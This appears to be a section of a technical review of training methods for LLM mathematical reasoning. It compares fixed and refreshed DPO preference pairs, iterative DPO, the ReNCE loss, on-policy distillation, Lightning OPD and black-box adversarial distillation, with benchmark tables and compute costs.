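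The test set should contain other problems of the same difficulty. With 300 problems and 64 attempts at each, the sampling error on a 3% pass rate is about 0.1 points, which is small enough to detect differences too small to measure on AIME. Repeating the experiment on problems with pass rates of 5%, 20% and 50% would then show at what pass rate, if any, the student's own answers become the better choice.

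## Replacing fixed pairs with fresh student samples

A fixed set of pairs like Light-R1's becomes outdated as training changes the student. In the counting example, five of the student's eight attempts multiplied 4 by 6 and ended in 37, while one forgot the overlap and ended in 41. Suppose that after training against 37, the student makes that mistake in only one attempt out of twenty but forgets the overlap in five. The rejected answer in the stored pair is still 37. Further updates lower the probability of text the student now rarely writes, which is when squeezing sets in, and don't address the mistake that has become more common.

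Fixed pairs become more of a problem the more training changes the student. Light-R1's student received only about 188 updates at a low learning rate, so its rejected answers had little time to go stale. For longer training, the two main remedies are to keep sampling the student and build new pairs from its latest answers, or to drop the pairs and have the teacher score every token of the student's new answers.

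### How often to refresh the pairs

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they refreshed the sampling model, the copy of the student that writes the answers. The student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the problems came from NuminaMath, a large public collection. For each problem, they paired one of the student's correct answers with one of its wrong answers, both chosen at random, and skipped the problem if the answers were all correct or all wrong.

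They also tested GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. It uses every answer in the group instead of a single pair, and the version they tested needs new samples for every update.

| Training | Sampling model refreshed | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
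| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Refreshing every 100 updates nearly doubled offline DPO's gain on MATH-500, from 6.3 points to 11.5. Refreshing more often brought no clear benefit. The differences among the last four rows are mostly within the noise, so the results don't show that either GRPO or DPO is better. Occasional refreshing is also easier to organise, because the sampling model can write the answers for the next 100 updates in parallel.

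Fresh samples may not explain all of the improvement. In some runs, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model whenever they refreshed the sampling model, because a fixed reference could lead to very short answers and lower accuracy. Updating the reference resets the implicit rewards to zero, which lets the student keep changing after the gradient in offline DPO would have faded. A run with fixed pairs and an updated reference would separate the two effects.

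Lanchantin and colleagues also tried adding an SFT term to DPO, as Pang and colleagues had done. It brought no benefit, which they attribute to their chosen answers losing little probability anyway. Likelihood displacement therefore seems to be a smaller problem when the student keeps writing both answers. One drawback of refreshing the pairs is that the student's choice of next token became much less varied during training, which could make it less likely to find a solution to a hard problem.

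I doubt these results carry over directly to pairs with a teacher's chosen answer. In these experiments, each refresh replaced both answers, so the chosen ones improved along with the student. In ORPO-Distill and SODA, where the teacher's answer stayed the same, replacing the student's old mistakes with fresh ones lowered the scores.

### Several rounds of DPO with a verifier

Samples can be refreshed much less often still. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on 8,000 MATH problems. They sampled new answers at the start of each round and checked them with a verifier, raising the sampling temperature in later rounds to get more varied answers. The resulting model, DPO-VP, averaged 48.2 on five mathematics tests, up from 32.0. Two reinforcement-learning methods that used the same starting model and amount of data,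 SimpleRL-Zero and PURE-VR, averaged 48.8 and 47.7. Two of the tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so the three methods' scores are too close to rank.

The difference in compute is clearer. Each DPO-VP round took three to three and a half hours on four A800 GPUs, so six rounds took at most 84 GPU-hours. SimpleRL-Zero took 1,152 GPU-hours on faster hardware (32 H100s for a day and a half), and PURE-VR took 192 (eight A100s for a day). Sampling already took about two thirds of DPO-VP's time, and its solutions were far shorter than R1's traces, so the same method would need much more compute for a student that reasons at length.

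In another of their experiments, one round of DPO on pairs written entirely by Qwen2.5-7B raised its average on four tests from 56.7 to 63.0, while SFT on DeepSeek-V3's solutions gave 62.5. So the student's own answers were as useful as a much stronger model's, although the two runs differed in loss as well as in who wrote the answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker student that solved about a fifth of MATH-500, the same kind of DPO raised the average only from 25.4 to 25.7.

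Tu and colleagues found that performance had nearly levelled off after three rounds, and they warn that DPO explores too little to keep improving in long training.

### ReNCE: one correct answer against all the wrong ones

The average scores for ReNCE and semi-online DPO, 63.0 and 57.8, suggest that the choice of loss matters a great deal. Apart from a margin term that hardly affected the scores, ReNCE's loss for a correct answer $y$ is

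$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s(y)}}{e^{s(y)}+\sum_{y'\ \text{wrong}}e^{s(y')}},\qquad s(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the student that wrote the group of answers. With a single wrong answer, the fraction equals $\sigma(s(y)-s(y'))$ and the loss is DPO's, with $\pi_{\text{old}}$ as the reference. With seven wrong answers, the first update pushes the correct one up with a weight of 0.875 instead of DPO's 0.5, and each wrong one down with 0.125. These are the weights that LUFFY gives a teacher's trace and seven failed attempts.

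Nearly half of the 5.2-point gap between ReNCE and DPO came from differences in problem filtering and other training settings. ReNCE trained only on problems where at least half of the student's eight attempts were wrong, while the DPO run excluded only problems where all eight attempts were right or all eight were wrong. When Zhang and Stratos used the stricter filter and the same other settings for both losses, the pairwise loss averaged 60.2 and ReNCE averaged 62.9. GRPO averaged 60.3, so DPO-style pairs again did about as well as GRPO once they were trained with the stricter filter.

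They also tested stale samples directly. Without the penalty that keeps the student near its previous version, refreshing the samples every 16 updates gave 61.4, and every 128 updates gave 60.4. Zhang and Stratos conclude that staying close to on-policy is critical, but a one-point difference on these tests is weak support for that. It fits just as well with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that samples up to 100 updates old are good enough.

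Training a student with 4 billion parameters took six days on eight A100s, or 1,152 GPU-hours. Light-R1 needed at most 576 GPU-hours on H800s for all the training of a student eight times as large, though that excludes sampling. Resampling needs no teacher, but the student has to generate new answers throughout training. Resampling also can't use problems that the student always fails.

### On-policy distillation

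On-policy distillation can use such problems. The student writes an answer, and the teacher assigns a probability to each of its tokens. Training then minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. This is called the reverse KL divergence because it swaps the two models in the KL divergence behind SFT. The teacher's log-probabilities dropped out of the SFT loss, but here training changes which tokens the student writes, so they have to stay in.

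A developer therefore needs the teacher's token probabilities, which Nanbeige4-3B's token-level loss also requires. Chen and colleagues note that the companies behind closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude provide only the generated text. DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, but the model splits text into tokens differently from Light-R1's Qwen student, so matching their tokens takes extra work.

For each token, the training signal, or advantage, is

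$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the student in the counting example writes "24" with probability 0.6 and the teacher gives that token a probability of 0.02, the advantage is −3.4, so training makes "24" less likely. When the two models give a token similar probabilities, the advantage is about zero. Because the method needs no verifier, it still works at a pass rate of zero.

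He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, measured whether following the teacher at a given step helps the student. For 30,000 steps by a student with 1.7 billion parameters, they kept the student's step or replaced it with one by a 4-billion-parameter teacher, then had the student finish the solution 128 times. The table gives the average change in the chance of a correct answer, in percentage points, compared with letting the student rewrite the step itself.

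| Result of the original attempt | Student's step | Teacher's step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +3.2 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −2.1 | +6.4 |

The student's column is less informative than the teacher's, partly reflecting selection, because successful attempts contain more good steps. A teacher's step was worth about nine times as much in a failed attempt as in a successful one, though failed attempts also tend to be on harder problems and leave more room for improvement. This supports bringing in the teacher where the student fails, as Light-R1 does, but here the student wrote everything after the replaced step.

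The advantage $A_t$ is only a rough guide to which steps are good. When averaged over a step, its correlation with the step's value was about +0.11 in failed attempts and −0.09 in successful ones. He and Li therefore used the teacher's scores only on failed attempts and reinforced successful ones.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B, average of 8 tests | Gemma-4-E2B, average of 8 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 53.5 |
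| GRPO | 50.5 | 58.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 54.0 | 58.4 |
| Both, split by outcome | 59.4 | 63.1 |

On-policy distillation with 100 updates matched or beat GRPO with 500. Combining the two did best by a wide margin. For the Qwen student, leaving out the teacher's scores lowered the combination's average to 50.0, and leaving out the reinforcement of successful attempts lowered it to 55.2.

### Lightning OPD: scoring the samples in advance

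Ordinary on-policy distillation keeps the teacher running throughout training. Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD*, avoid this by going back to fixed samples. They sample one answer per problem from the SFT student, have the teacher score these answers, and store the scores. Training then recomputes only the student's log-probabilities. The results below are for Qwen3-8B-Base, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher and 17,000 mathematics problems. HMMT is a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT.

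| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPU-hours after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.7 | 51.7 | 36.9 | – |
| On-policy distillation | 68.5 | 59.0 | 39.4 | 120 |
| Lightning OPD | 69.9 | 59.2 | 41.9 | 30 |

Stored scores worked at least as well as a live teacher with a quarter of the compute. Sampling took 10 of the 30 GPU-hours, scoring 4 and training 16. The AIME gains of 6.2 and 7.5 points are close to the 4.7 and 7.5 points that an Olmo 3 student of similar size gained from fixed pairs. They are well above Light-R1's gains, but Light-R1's student was stronger and trained on far fewer problems.

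*Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason why stale samples work in offline on-policy distillation even though they may be a problem for DPO. It shows that training on stored samples amounts to minimising $\tfrac12\sum_t A_t^2$, so each token's target is the teacher's probability, and training stops pushing once the student reaches it. DPO has no such target and can keep pushing down the probability of a rejected answer.

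But the target covers only the token in the stored answer. Training can lower the probability of "24" from 0.6 to 0.02 without determining whether the rest goes to the correct "12" or to another mistake. With fresh samples, the student would soon write the new mistake and the teacher would penalise it. Sun and colleagues found that this gap can matter. They trained a 4-billion-parameter student to answer questions by searching for information over several turns, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. Its average score fell from 45.2 to 42.1 with Lightning OPD, but rose to 48.4 with a live teacher. Storing the probabilities of several likely tokens at selected positions raised it to 49.5, using about a tenth of the live teacher's GPU-hours. The student and teacher disagreed more on this task than on mathematics, where Lightning OPD did improve the student.

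The method also depends on using the same teacher for SFT and distillation. When Wu and colleagues used Qwen3-32B for SFT and QwQ-32B for scoring, Lightning OPD's AIME 2024 score was 6.8 points lower, slightly below the student's starting score. With a live teacher, the same mismatch lowered the score by 3.7 points. Light-R1 used R1 for both stages, although nobody has shown that a shared teacher matters as much for preference pairs.

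### Teachers known only by their text

When a closed teacher doesn't reveal its probabilities, a second model can provide the training signal instead. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) train a discriminator to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and reward the student for fresh answers that the discriminator scores like the teacher's. The discriminator keeps learning as the student improves. In a chat test, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained this way performed comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat.

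This method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), gives one score for the whole answer, so it doesn't locate the mistake. The score also measures resemblance to the teacher, which makes style a bigger problem than in a verified pair. A wrong solution in GPT-5's style could score higher than a correct one in the student's style. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the reward depends on which student answers the discriminator trains on. It adds persistent comparisons to make the reward more stable, while the student still learns from fresh samples.

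The methods differ in what they need:

| Method | Student sampled | Needed from the teacher | Verifier | Can use problems the student never solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed teacher–student pairs | Once | Correct answers | Yes | Yes |
| Resampled student pairs | Repeatedly | Nothing | Yes | No |
| On-policy distillation | Repeatedly | Token probabilities throughout training | No | Yes |
| Lightning OPD | Once | Token probabilities, computed once | No | Yes |
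| GAD | Repeatedly | Answers | No | Yes |

None of these experiments compares a new method with fixed teacher–student pairs when both start from the same model. Fixed pairs are still a reasonable choice for a developer with a closed teacher and a limited budget. If the teacher is open and uses the same tokens as the student, Lightning OPD looks better for mathematics because it costs little and shows where the student went wrong.

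### Preference stages in open training reports

Instella-MoE's training, described in a September 2026 report, included both a preference stage and on-policy distillation. The preference stage, DPO, came directly after SFT and raised the average over 12 tests from 71.6 to 72.7. Nearly half of that gain came from AlpacaEval, a chat test. The AIME 2025 score rose by 1.9 points, and the AIME 2024 score didn't change.

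Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the DPO model to follow instructions. This raised its IFEval score from 77.1 to 84.1 but lowered its AIME 2025 score from 73.2 to 65.2. To keep both abilities, they returned to the DPO model and distilled from two teachers. The instruction-trained model scored the student's answers to instruction prompts, and a frozen copy of the DPO model scored all the others. The final model reached 83.7 on IFEval and 73.4 on AIME 2025. This distillation stage followed the preference stage and served a different purpose. Because the mathematics teacher was the student's own starting point, distillation could preserve the student's mathematical ability but add little to it.

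Olmo 3 Think and Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, both from 2025, also use DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning. The measured gain from this stage can depend heavily on the evaluation. Ettinger and colleagues reported that DPO raised the 7B Olmo model's average by 2.6 points and its AIME 2024 score by 5.0. When Liu and colleagues tested the published versions of that model, the average rose by only 0.5 points, from 69.3 to 69.8, and the AIME 2024 score by 0.1. They used a different set of tests, which can explain some of the difference in the averages but not the difference on AIME. The SFT model's AIME score was 75.2 in their evaluation and 69.6 in the original one, so differences in sampling settings or length limits may have left DPO less room to improve it.
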